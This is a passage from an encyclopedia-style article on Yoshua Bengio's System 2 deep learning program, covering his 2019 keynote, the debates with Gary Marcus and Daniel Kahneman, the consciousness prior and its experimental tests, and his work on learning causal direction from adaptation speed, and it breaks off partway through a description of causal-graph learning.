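# Yoshua Bengio's "System 2 deep learning" research program

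## The 2019 keynote and the AAAI 2020 discussion

System 2 deep learning is a research program that Yoshua Bengio, a computer science professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the AI institute Mila, began to set out in 2017. Deep learning is the branch of AI that trains artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units whose connection strengths training gradually adjusts to improve the network's outputs. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, for their work on deep learning. Bengio argued that deep learning had become very good at things people do quickly and without reflection, but remained poor at deliberate reasoning, at cause and effect, and at situations unlike those in its training data. He doubted that bigger networks and more data would close the gap, and he did not want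 to return to the hand-written rules of earlier AI. He proposed to keep neural networks and build new assumptions into them, some borrowed from research on human consciousness.

Bengio gave the best-known statement of the program in his keynote on 11 December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference held that year in Vancouver. He presented a second version two months later in New York, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

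### Kahneman's two systems

Bengio took his vocabulary from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book by Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics. Stanovich and West, not Kahneman, coined the labels "System 1" and "System 2," according to Scientific American's *Kahneman's Clarity*.

Kahneman liked to explain the difference between System 1 and System 2 with two arithmetic problems, and did so again in the January 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Daniel Kahneman*. The answer to "two plus two" comes to mind by itself, but 27 times 14 brings to mind only a procedure, and working through its steps takes time, fills short-term memory and leaves little room for doing anything else. Kahneman considered effort the main distinction, because System 2 draws on a limited capacity for it and System 1 needs essentially none. He thought the word "system" was useful but somewhat misleading,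 and found it easier to think of System 1 as a family of activities.

System 1 in this sense includes more than instinct. It also covers skills that practice has made automatic, such as driving, speaking, and the intuition of a strong chess player, to whom only good moves occur. Kahneman told Fridman that System 1 does its job much better than System 2 does its own.

### Some terms from machine learning

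A network's training distribution describes how likely each input is to appear among the examples it learns from. Classical learning theory assumes that these examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution *P*, and that the cases the network later handles come from the same *P*. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". When it holds, a network's score on examples held out of training is a fair guide to how well it will perform in use.

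Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well on new cases from a distribution *Q* that differs from the training distribution *P*. Systematic generalization is the more specific ability to understand new combinations of known concepts, including those with zero probability under *P*.

Infinitely many rules can fit the same set of examples while giving different answers for new inputs. A learning method therefore needs an inductive bias, or prior, which is a built-in assumption that makes it favor some of those rules over others. For example, convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, are built on the assumption that a visual feature useful in one part of a picture is useful everywhere else in it.

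Attention is a learned mechanism for selecting information. The network gives each available item *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on the weighted sum Σ*w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ of the items' contents *v*ᵢ. When one weight is close to one, the network in effect selects a single item. Because the weights vary smoothly, the network can learn which items to select through ordinary training. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, relies heavily on attention.

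### What the keynote said was missing

Bengio (2019) opened *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* with a slide that praised the century's progress and then asked whether it was enough to keep growing datasets, models and computer speed: "Just get a bigger brain?" He listed several reasons for doubt, namely the amount of data networks need, their dependence on human-provided labels, and their stupid errors. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), which reports his spoken remarks, illustrates the need for data with OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play before it beat the world champions.

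The slide that gave the talk its name has two columns. System 1 is "intuitive, fast, unconscious, non-linguistic, habitual", with "Current DL" (deep learning) written beneath it. System 2 is slow, logical, sequential, conscious and linguistic, and covers planning and reasoning, with "Future DL" beneath it. Bengio's heading describes these as categories of cognitive tasks as well as systems, so the slide need not commit him to two separate organs in the brain. In the talk, he gave the example of driving. A driver in a familiar neighbourhood can chat with passengers and hardly notice the route, but in an unfamiliar one has to read signs, consult a map and concentrate.

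He then named three things that deep learning lacked on the way to human-level AI:

- generalization to new distributions, and transfer of knowledge from one task to another
- higher-level cognition, under which he put high-level concepts, the ability to compose them, and causality
- the perspective of an agent, meaning a system that acts, builds better models of the world and goes looking for knowledge

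Bengio said that the three were connected. An agent changes the distribution of its own data whenever it acts. Other agents change it too, as does a move to another place, a new sensor or a new goal, so the i.i.d. assumption routinely fails for agents. That assumption had justified generalizing from old cases to new ones, and Bengio argued that anyone who gives it up has to supply another. He based this on the "no free lunch" theorem, which he glossed as ruling out any completely general intelligence. He took his candidates for new assumptions from high-level cognition. One was that a thought involves only a few concepts at a time (the consciousness prior). Another was that a change in the data usually comes from an intervention on a few causes, while everything else stays the same.

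He also criticised engineers' usual practice of shuffling data from many times and places before splitting them into training and test sets. Shuffling forces the i.i.d. assumption to hold, but TechTalks quotes him as saying that "we destroy important information about those changes in distribution". He wanted the learner to see the changes and use them to work out how the world varies.

Bengio's slide illustrates systematic generalization with a person who escapes from a car by hitting the window with a headrest. The person may never have seen anyone do this, but can combine what they know about headrests, glass and hitting. Bengio describes deep learning of the time as "not very successful" at this and cites two sets of experiments. The example also shows how hard the idea is to test. The headrest trick is a popular safety tip, so it is very probably in the training data of a network trained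 on much of the internet. If it is, a correct answer from that network is no evidence of recombination. The New York version of the slides replaces the headrest example with driving in an unknown city.

Bengio held to this diagnosis in an IJCAI 2021 talk. AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021) describes the same aim of bringing agency, causality and ideas from human intelligence into deep learning to improve out-of-distribution generalization. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) quote him as calling in that talk for "a new learning theory" to deal with such generalization.

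### Symbolic AI and the debate with Gary Marcus

Symbolic AI, which dominated the field before machine learning, had specialized in reasoning, planning and recombining concepts. A symbolic program stores knowledge as explicit statements and derives new ones by rules. Bengio devoted a slide to the comparison with symbolic AI and treated it fairly generously. He wanted its systematic generalization, knowledge in small exchangeable pieces, and variables and references, so that a piece of knowledge such as "if *x* supports *y* and *x* moves, *y* moves" applies to any *x* and *y* without the system relearning it for cups, tables and trucks.

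He objected to how symbolic systems get and use their knowledge. People had to write the rules, which does not scale, and the symbols were not grounded in perception, which would have given them meaning. A symbol is also all-or-nothing, whereas a neural network represents a concept as a pattern over many numbers, and what it learns about one concept carries over to similar ones. Symbolic search through possible inferences is slow unless training guides it toward promising ones, and rules handle uncertainty poorly. He assigned grounding and search guidance to System 1, and ended the talk with the hypothesis that System 2 would be efficient only on top of a good System 1.

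In Bengio's proposal, attention would supply the variables. He pointed out that when part of a network receives a value through attention, it also needs information about where the value came from, so each item should carry a name, or key, along with its content. A module can then work on whichever named object attention selects, much as a function in a computer program works on whatever argument it gets. Programmers call this indirection, and the network would have to learn it.

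A member of the Vancouver audience called the result a hybrid of neural and symbolic AI. Bengio rejected the label, TechTalks reports. Twelve days later, on 23 December 2019, he debated the question at Mila with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Vincent Boucher moderated. Marcus had argued for at least a year, for instance in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), that AI would need both deep learning and symbol manipulation. In the debate, as Hamilton and colleagues quote him, he called it "unrealistic" to expect "a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning". Bengio answered that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework".

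Marcus made the longer case the following February in a paper in which he tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on short stories (Marcus, 2020). When asked where someone's dry cleaning was, the model answered with a location, but the wrong one, because it had not kept track of what had happened. Marcus wanted a "more stable substrate." In a passage that *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) reproduces, he expressed sympathy with Bengio's techniques for extracting causal relations and modular structure but worried that they would not suffice. He thought a robust system must routinely acquire and manipulate abstract knowledge and use it to reason over internal models of the outside world.

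AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that the two agreed on building hybrid systems but disagreed over terminology and history. That agreement seems at odds with Bengio's rejection of the hybrid label in Vancouver, but the dispute over terminology did continue after the debate. According to Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, the two men exchanged written replies over the following days, including a definition of deep learning from Bengio and an essay by Marcus on terminology. Marcus later told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had described deep learning's only commitment as being neurologically based. Under a definition that loose, almost any future system would count as deep learning, and much of the disagreement is about what to call these systems.

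Apart from the name, there was a substantive disagreement over whether exact operations on symbols should be built in or learned. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who advocate combining neural and symbolic methods, argue for building them in. If a network has learned to add two handwritten digits, or to copy its input unchanged, the operation should be precise and work for every number. Ordinary symbolic computation guarantees this, but a network that has only approximated addition on its training examples does not. Bengio's approach offered no guarantee of exactness, but it didn't require anyone to decide in advance which operations the system would need. Neither side had a system in 2019 that settled the matter.

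### Two events at AAAI 2020

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, the three Turing laureates, took part in two separate events at the AAAI conference in February 2020. One was a special event that AAAI's published programme lists for Sunday 9 February, from 5:20 to 7:20 in the evening, with a talk by each laureate and then a panel. Kahneman is not listed in that entry, but he joined the three laureates in a separate conversation on thinking fast and slow, moderated by Francesca Rossi of IBM. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb discuss the two events together when they report "a clear convergence" on integrating symbolic reasoning with deep learning, and it is not possible to tell which event they are describing.

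The talks of 9 February proposed three different directions for deep learning. Hinton wanted better structure for vision. He complained that convolutional networks cope when an object shifts across the picture but do much less well when it rotates or changes size, so engineers have to train them on many viewpoints. He proposed using capsules, groups of neurons that each stand for one familiar shape or part. According to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020), a capsule contains a unit for whether the shape is present, a matrix for its position relative to the camera, and a vector for properties such as colour and deformation. The geometrical relation between a whole and its parts is a matrix operation that stays the same from every viewpoint, so a network that represents it should recognise the object from a new angle without further training. In a modest demonstration, the capsules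 sorted handwritten digits into clusters without labels.

LeCun said that most of the limits people ascribe to deep learning are limits of supervised learning, which depends on labelled examples. He favoured self-supervised learning, in which the network learns about the world by predicting hidden parts of its input before it learns any task. This already worked for text. It worked badly for video because a network can list probabilities for every word in a dictionary but not for every possible next frame, so it predicts a blurred average. Synced's *AAAI 2020* (2020) reports that LeCun also said nobody seemed to have a good answer to two further challenges: making reasoning compatible with gradient-based learning, and learning to plan complex sequences of actions.

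Those two challenges are close to what Bengio meant by System 2, and his was the only one of the three talks to focus on them. The programme had announced a general lecture, "Deep Learning for AI", but he showed slides titled *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (Bengio, 2020), which closely follow the December keynote, with a new opening on priors. He argued that no intelligence is completely general, so the question is which assumptions to build in. He favoured simple, unspecialised ones, because evolution is more likely to have discovered them and they apply in more settings. A powerful prior can reduce the number of examples a learner needs by up to an exponential factor, but the slides offer only early results on whether Bengio's priors were the right ones.

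Hinton and Bengio both wanted to build structure into neural networks. Hinton based it on the geometry of objects and Bengio on the form of conscious thought, while LeCun expected more from a better source of training data. None of them proposed abandoning gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network. When someone at that evening's panel asked how they would reconcile their work with more traditional approaches, Hinton called gradient descent in very large systems "all we've discovered so far" and suggested trying to learn reasoning the same way.

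### Kahneman on the comparison

Kahneman agreed with part of Bengio's mapping. In the January 2020 interview, he told Fridman that deep learning was "more like a system one product than like a system two product" because it matches patterns and anticipates what comes next. He added that it could not reason, had no causality and could not represent meaning, and that translation programs "really don't know what they're talking about" without some perceptual contact with the world.

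Kahneman was less accommodating at the AAAI conversation with Rossi the following month. He repeated that he had not coined the terms for the two systems and preferred to speak of implicit and explicit thinking. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb quote him as saying that "System 1 certainly knows language" and that System 2 involves "certain manipulation of symbols". As they note, the first remark contradicts Bengio's account, since Bengio's slide lists "non-linguistic" under System 1. The remark is consistent with Kahneman's 2011 book, which already counts reading among the skills System 1 has learned, in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces.

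D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also report that Kahneman saw a need for a symbolic System 2 layer on top of deep learning, which would put him on Marcus's side, but the words they quote are weaker. Bengio agreed that System 2 manipulates concepts and variables, and disputed only that something other than a neural network has to do the manipulating. When the same conversation turned to compact formulas such as *F* = *ma*, Bengio replied that they must have come from someone's brain.

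Kahneman went furthest on 23 December 2020, at a second Montreal debate, which Marcus moderated. Montreal.AI's *AI DEBATE 2* (2020) lists his contribution as "System 1 is not non-symbolic". In the machine-made transcript in HackerNoon's *Artificial Intelligence Drawing Inspiration From Human Capabilities*, he describes System 1 as what happens to a person and System 2 as what a person does. He said the basic component of System 1 is a representation of the world that is rich enough to allow something like a simulation of it. He added that people are automatically surprised when an event does not fit this representation. Because surprise involves a comparison with what would have been normal, he concluded that common sense and causality have to be in System 1. Hamilton and colleagues also quote him as saying at the debate that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should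 have been".

Bengio's statements about counterfactual thinking are not entirely consistent. In January he had listed imagining "counterfactual things that haven't happened" among the abilities that came with System 2, but in December he assigned much counterfactual thinking to System 1. He may have meant deliberate imagining in January and the automatic sense that something is wrong in December.

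Kahneman's December account poses a problem for the two-column slide. Bengio had placed causality in the higher-level cognition that would take deep learning from System 1 to System 2. If Kahneman was right, the deep learning of 2019 also lacked a good part of System 1, including the model of the world that makes fast judgments sensible. The driving example still holds, because finding one's way in a strange city takes effort and proceeds step by step, which is System 2 by any definition. The technical program is also unaffected, since an experimenter can measure whether a network copes with a new distribution without deciding which system that ability belongs to. But the slide suggests adding a slow, deliberate stage to a fast one that already works, when much of the causal knowledge, as Kahneman's description suggests, belongs in the fast stage.

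## The consciousness prior: a few concepts at a time

Bengio proposed one of his new assumptions in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), two years before the keynote. He suggested that statements worth thinking about usually involve only a few concepts, and that a network should learn concepts for which this holds. The short paper sketches a design for a learning agent and suggests ways to test it, but reports no experiments.

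### From observation to thought

The agent observes the world one step at a time. At time *t* it receives an observation *s*ₜ, such as a camera image, and an encoder *F* turns this into a high-level description of the situation:

*h*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

*F* is a recurrent network. It takes its previous output *h*ₜ₋₁ as input along with the new observation, so *h*ₜ can contain information from earlier observations. Bengio compares *h*ₜ to the content of almost the whole brain at one moment, and later calls it the unconscious state.

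A second recurrent network, *C*, uses attention to pick a very small part of it:

*c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the conscious state, the content of a single thought. The previous thought *c*ₜ₋₁ is an input, so one thought can lead to the next. The last input, *z*ₜ, is random noise. It lets the same situation produce different thoughts, which is useful for exploring several interpretations or plans.

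A thought can be a claim about the future, so the agent needs a way to check it. A verifier network outputs a single number, *V*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋ₖ), that measures how well a thought from *k* steps ago fits what the agent knows now. This number could be an estimate of the probability that the claim is true. A fourth network puts thoughts into words, *u*ₜ = *U*(*c*ₜ, *u*ₜ₋₁), where *u*ₜ is the current utterance and *u*ₜ₋₁ is the previous one.

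Bengio's example is a pile of blocks that is about to fall. Even people cannot predict where each block will land, so a network that has to predict the next images pixel by pixel faces an enormous number of possibilities. It is much easier to predict whether the pile will fall off the table. In the equations, *s*ₜ would be the images and *h*ₜ would describe everything in the scene, down to the colour of each block. *C* would form a thought by selecting only the pile, the table and the expected outcome, and *U* could express it as "the pile will fall off the table". Once the blocks have landed, *V* would compare that thought with the new *h*ₜ.

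The prior comes from the small size of *c*ₜ. If predictions can use only a few elements, the encoder *F* has to produce a representation in which a few elements are enough to make a useful prediction. During training, prediction errors propagate back through *C* into *F*, so the limit on the size of thoughts also shapes the unconscious state they come from.

Bengio wanted attention to pass along a name with each value, and these names also help the verifier match predictions to outcomes. If a thought mixes a variable's name with its predicted value, a badly wrong prediction may differ so much from the outcome that the verifier fails to match them, and the agent misses a strong training signal.

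Bengio expected a thought to be richer than the sentence that expresses it, since visual imagery, for example, is hard to put into words. But he thought language could help the encoder. A teacher's sentence names only a few things, and training the agent to connect its thoughts with such sentences would push the elements of *h*ₜ toward concepts that have words. He hoped this would make it easier to get explanations from neural networks, which is also an aim of his later safety work.

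### Consciousness and the global workspace

Bengio uses "consciousness" to mean attentive awareness, the ability to focus on information that is then available for verbal report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. He explicitly sets aside qualia, the felt quality of experience, and the paper does not imply that a network built this way would feel anything.

The consciousness prior is now usually introduced through global workspace theory, which the 2017 text does not cite. Bengio made the theory a foundation of the paper in a December 2019 revision, when he also added the link to Kahneman's System 2. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a model of the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel. Attention selects a few pieces of information for a workspace of very limited capacity,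 which broadcasts them to all the processes. A person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives the example of a fire. One specialist may detect it by smell and another by sight, but the specialist that plans an escape needs the same message either way. Sharing one channel therefore forces the specialists to develop a common code, which should make it easier to combine them in new ways.

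Bengio took the bottleneck and the broadcast from the theory. In the revision he also gave the agent a memory that stores only conscious states. This fits the theory, in which people quickly forget what they were never aware of. His own contribution was a statistical reason for having a bottleneck. A workspace that holds only a few items loses little if each piece of knowledge involves only a few variables, but it would be a handicap if understanding the world required relating hundreds of variables at once.

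### The sparse factor graph

The revised paper states this assumption mathematically. Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ be the high-level variables. Their joint distribution gives the probability of every possible combination of their values, and a factor graph writes it as a product:

*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = (1/*Z*) ∏ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*S*ⱼ)

Each *S*ⱼ is a subset of the variables. The factor *f*ⱼ is a function that gives a high number to compatible combinations of their values and a low number to incompatible ones. The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Any distribution can take this form, if necessary with a single factor over all the variables. The consciousness prior is the assumption that the graph is sparse, meaning that every *S*ⱼ is small.

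Splitting the joint distribution into small factors can greatly reduce how many numbers a learner must estimate. A full table for ten true-or-false variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. If the variables instead form a chain, in which one factor links *X*₁ and *X*₂, another links *X*₂ and *X*₃, and so on, there are nine factors with four entries each, or 36 numbers in all. With thirty variables, the full table has more than a billion entries and the chain has 116. *X*₁ can still influence *X*₁₀ through the variables in between. With fewer numbers to estimate, the learner needs fewer examples, provided that the world has this structure.

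Bengio also expected most factors to be strong, meaning that some of their variables largely determine the others. Goyal and Bengio give the example "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", a confident prediction that involves very few things. They contrast this with images, where they say it is very difficult to predict one pixel from three others. This is somewhat overstated, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but that similarity doesn't show where the ball is going. Because the assumption is plausible only for the right variables, it can help an encoder find them.

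Sparsity is different from independence. Many researchers tried to get networks to "disentangle" concepts, so that each one can be read off separately, by training them to make the concepts statistically independent. Bengio objected in his keynote slides that a hand and a ball are separate concepts but not independent ones. Suppose a factor for "the hand opens" and "the ball falls" has the value 9 when both happen or neither does, and 1 otherwise. The four values add up to 20, so each event has probability 10/20, but they happen together with probability 9/20, where independence would make it 1/4. A network forced to make its variables independent could not use "hand" and "ball" as two of them. Goyal and Bengio point to studies of image-generating networks whose top-level variables are independent by construction. Those variables generally do not correspond to anything a word or short phrase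 could express, but many units in slightly lower layers do.

Bengio's main evidence for sparsity is that sentences are short. This is suggestive, but a short sentence relies on a lot that the listener already knows. For example, saying that a dropped ball will reach the ground assumes that there is no table under it and no string attached to it. Goyal and Bengio accept that words are mostly pointers to intuitive knowledge that nobody can fully verbalise, and they claim sparsity only for knowledge that people can put into words.

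The factor graph describes what the agent believes, and attention is part of how the agent uses those beliefs. Bengio expected a system to use attention to select only the parts of the graph relevant to the current goal, a few variables at a time, rather than write out the whole graph.

### What should train the attention

"The Consciousness Prior" raises a serious difficulty with its own proposal. Suppose that attention selects some elements *B* of the current state and uses them to predict some future elements *A*. Training can improve both the prediction and the encoder by maximising log *P*(*A*|*B*), the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to what happened. But this signal cannot teach attention which *A* and *B* to choose, because the easiest way to score well is to predict something trivial. In the blocks example, the agent could always predict that the table will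 still be there.

Bengio suggested that the agent's actual reward should ultimately train attention instead, since useful thoughts lead to better decisions. He added that a bonus for variety might help attention cover many different predictions. In the 2019 revision, he still called what should train attention an open question.

Bengio recommended starting with toy problems and without language, so that any concepts the agent found would come from the training method and not from human words. The systems that his group and other researchers later built mostly avoided the difficulty by training attention on a specific task, with correct answers or rewards.

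### Attempts to build it

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Consciousness Flow*, applied the idea to knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things such as people, teams and places. Given an athlete and the relation "plays for team", their system has to find the team. An "unconscious" network passes messages across the whole graph without using the question as input. A "conscious" network works only on a small part of the graph, which starts at the athlete and grows as attention moves along the links. For the American football player Michael Turner, one of the routes to the right answer, the Falcons, went through the team's home stadium.

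On the benchmark FB15K-237, the system ranked the correct answer first 28.6% of the time, compared with 24.1% for RotatE, the best of the earlier methods. RotatE placed the correct answer in the top ten slightly more often (53.3% compared with 53.0%), and it scored higher than the system on every measure on two older benchmarks. Xu and colleagues took the other methods' scores from published papers and did not rerun those methods.

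These results provide little evidence about the prior. Switching off the unconscious network reduced accuracy only slightly on the benchmark where they tried it. Attending to more nodes at each step was important for performance, and their graphics card's memory limited how many they could use. One would not expect this if narrow attention were the source of the gain. The nodes were also ready-made concepts, so the system did not have to discover any.

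*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, including Bengio, 2021) followed global workspace theory more closely. In a standard transformer, every position exchanges information with every other. The paper replaced this with a workspace of a few memory slots. The positions, or separate modules in other networks, compete to write into the slots, and all of them then read the result. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of positions or modules instead of the square of that number.

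The gains varied a lot by task. In a test of tracking a hidden object through a video, the best workspace version scored 71.33% and the ordinary transformer 70.83%, a difference that may be noise given the reported spreads of 0.34 and 0.44 points. On Atari games, adding the workspace to Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, an earlier modular network from Bengio's group, gave median performance ratios of 1.13 and 1.11 for the two games in each pair. The effect was much larger when a modular network called SCOFF had to predict the motion of bouncing balls:

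| Workspace slots | Separation of the balls (higher is better) | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

This is some of the better evidence for the prior, because too much capacity hurt performance as well as too little, and the network had to separate the balls itself. But these datasets have only three to eight balls, so the workspace may simply work best when it has about as many slots as there are things to track.

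Goyal and colleagues also tested whether extra attention could replace the workspace. On questions about coloured shapes, a transformer that applied ordinary attention twice in each layer did significantly worse than the workspace version. Erasing the workspace at every layer made learning much slower. Extra attention therefore does not explain the gain on that task, but part of the gain comes from memory that persists across layers, which is separate from the assumption that a thought contains only a few concepts.

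The cleanest comparison is in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, again including Bengio. Their agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and plans by imagining the results of its moves. One version imagines changes to all 64 cells. The other first selects 8 cells and imagines changes only to those. The two did about equally well on new grids of the kind they had trained on. When the group rotated the layout and varied the amount of lava, the version limited to 8 cells did clearly better, over 20 independent runs. Both versions use attention throughout, so the improvement comes from the restriction and not from attention in general. However, the worlds are tiny, the grid supplies the objects, and the group says the architecture can require careful tuning.

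Ordinary attention does not by itself limit the selection to a few concepts, because its weights are rarely exactly zero and a little of everything gets through. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that continues this work, warns against applying self-attention to the contents before the selection. Each selected item would then be a mixture of all the objects, so the bottleneck would no longer restrict anything.

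A network can also have a workspace without relying on it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) trained a model with a built-in broadcast, and the model answered every test question correctly. The paper then set everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero, and the model still got 2,017 of 2,048 answers right. One module could read all the facts and had learned to answer the questions by itself.

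He and Wu's main test replaces a message inside the network with one from a different story. In the first story, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen with the football. The model processes the first story with the second story's message inserted, and is asked where the football is. If it answers "room", it ignored the message. If it answers "kitchen", it repeated a finished answer from the message. If it answers "hospital", it combined the message that Bill has the ball with what it already knew about where Bill is. Models whose modules each held only part of the facts answered "hospital" in 97% of cases. A slot-based workspace in the style of Goyal and colleagues also showed signs of combining information. He and Wu point out that earlier studies of trained workspaces measured only performance and the effect of removing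 parts, which can show that a workspace helps but not what it does.

More recent work has applied the idea to large language models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes how adding an explicit workspace to pretrained models improved their reasoning. Broadcasting fewer components kept much of the improvement, so in that case the narrow bottleneck mainly saved computation. He and Wu also cite a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that reports workspace-like representations in pretrained language models. If that finding holds up, ordinary training can produce at least some of the structure that Bengio proposed to build in.

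## Causal learning, modular networks and generalization to new situations

Besides the consciousness prior, the keynote includes an assumption about how the relations between high-level variables change. This assumption, the localized change hypothesis, is that a shift in the data usually comes from an intervention on one or a few causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the process by which a variable's direct causes determine its value. An intervention is an action or event that sets a variable or alters its mechanism.

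In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) defend the hypothesis by pointing out that agents can rarely influence many causal variables at once. Their example is rain and umbrellas. If the weather turns wetter, more umbrellas open, but people respond to rain as they did before. Opening an umbrella does not affect the weather.

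If a learner's knowledge is divided into parts that match the real mechanisms, it would have to correct only one part after an intervention, and a few examples might be enough. This argument requires that the learner has found the right variables and that the change is local. It also assumes that a learner with fewer parts to correct will learn faster, which is not obvious.

### Counting what has to be relearned

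Suppose that *A* causes *B*. A learner can write their joint distribution in the causal direction, as *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*|*A*), or in the reverse direction, as *P*(*B*)*P*(*A*|*B*). With plenty of data from a single distribution, both versions end up making the same predictions, so a test on held-out data cannot reveal which one is causal. They come apart when something changes. In this made-up illustration, it rains on 20% of days in one month and 60% in the next:

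| Direction | Probability | Dry month | Wet month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Causal | Open umbrella, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | Open umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverse | Open umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Reverse | Rain, given an open umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Reverse | Rain, given a closed umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The causal learner has to correct one number. The reverse learner has to correct all three.

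The difference grows with the number of values. If *A* and *B* each have *N* possible values, *P*(*A*) has *N* − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities must add up to one. *P*(*B*|*A*) has *N*(*N* − 1), because it needs *N* − 1 for each value of *A*. For *N* = 10, these counts are 9 and 90. When only *P*(*A*) changes, a learner using the causal version must relearn 9 parameters. In the reverse version, the change alters both parts through Bayes' rule, *P*(*A*|*B*) = *P*(*B*|*A*)*P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*), so the learner must relearn all *N*² − 1 = 99.

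The advantage depends heavily on what the intervention changes. If it changes *P*(*B*|*A*) instead, the same count gives 90 parameters for the causal version and 99 for the reverse one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit would then be smaller.

They tested the count in 10,000 simulations with ten-valued variables, using 100 training distributions and 100 altered versions of each. Only *P*(*A*) changed. The causal model adapted faster, and the gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples. With more examples, the reverse model caught up.

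### Using adaptation speed to find the causal direction

If the true direction adapts faster, a learner can use the speed of adaptation to work out which direction is true. Bengio and colleagues assign the hypothesis "*A* causes *B*" a probability σ(γ) = 1/(1 + *e*^−γ), where γ is an adjustable number. After each change of distribution, both models go through a short run of new examples, predicting each one and then training on it. A model's score, *L*, is the product of the probabilities it gave to what happened. A model that adapts quickly starts giving good predictions sooner and so gets a higher score. The method adjusts γ to reduce this quantity:

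*R* = −log[σ(γ)*L*(*A*→*B*) + (1 − σ(γ))*L*(*B*→*A*)]

The slope of *R* with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ is log *L*(*A*→*B*) − log *L*(*B*→*A*), the causal model's lead. If γ starts at 0, so that both directions have probability 0.5, and Δ = 2, the slope is 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38, and gradient descent raises γ. The value 0.88 is the Bayesian posterior probability that *A* causes *B*, which combines the starting probability with the new data.

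In the experiments, the probability of the true direction rose from 0.5 to about 1 within 500 such runs, for variables with 10 values and with 100. The learner had no information about what had changed. Shuffling the data would have erased the signal, so the result is a concrete example of Bengio's complaint about shuffled datasets.

In these experiments the learner received *A* and *B* directly, whereas a robot receives pixels and has to find the variables itself. Bengio and colleagues also tested a small version of this harder problem. They used a rotation to mix *A* and *B* into two observed numbers, and trained an encoder to undo the rotation while it learned the causal direction. The method needs the right variables, because if the encoder outputs equal mixtures of *A* and *B*, neither direction adapts faster. The encoder did find a correct angle, but that angle was its only parameter,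 and an encoder for images has millions.

### When the effect changes

In all their experiments on causal direction, Bengio and colleagues intervened only on the cause. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020), Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues intervened on the effect as well. They also found a gap in the counting argument, because standard guarantees for gradient descent typically do not depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend more on how far the parameters have to move, measured by the squared distance between the old parameters and the best new ones.

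For interventions on the cause, Le Priol and colleagues gave the original result a firmer basis by proving that the reverse model has at least *K* times as far to go as the causal model, where *K* is the number of values each variable can take. For interventions on the effect, which replaced *B*'s mechanism with one that ignores *A*, which model adapts faster depends on the particular distributions. The reverse model adapted faster in simulations with *K* = 20 that drew the distributions in the same way as the original paper. The abstract describes this as "falsifying the initial hypothesis" that the causal model always adapts fastest.

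The idea is still useful if both kinds of intervention occur. In those simulations, an even mixture of the two favoured the causal model, because its advantage under one kind was larger than its disadvantage under the other. When Le Priol and colleagues drew the distributions differently, the causal model had a slight advantage for interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage for interventions on the effect. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) also found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models. The causal models' updates were concentrated in the modules the intervention affected, as the localized change hypothesis predicts, but they gained much less speed than a comparison of 9 with 99 would suggest.

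### More variables and unknown interventions

With more variables, a learner cannot compare whole causal graphs one by one. Thirteen variables allow 156 possible arrows from one variable to another, and so 2¹⁵⁶ ways of including or omitting them. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, kept a separate probability for each arrow and repeated three steps:

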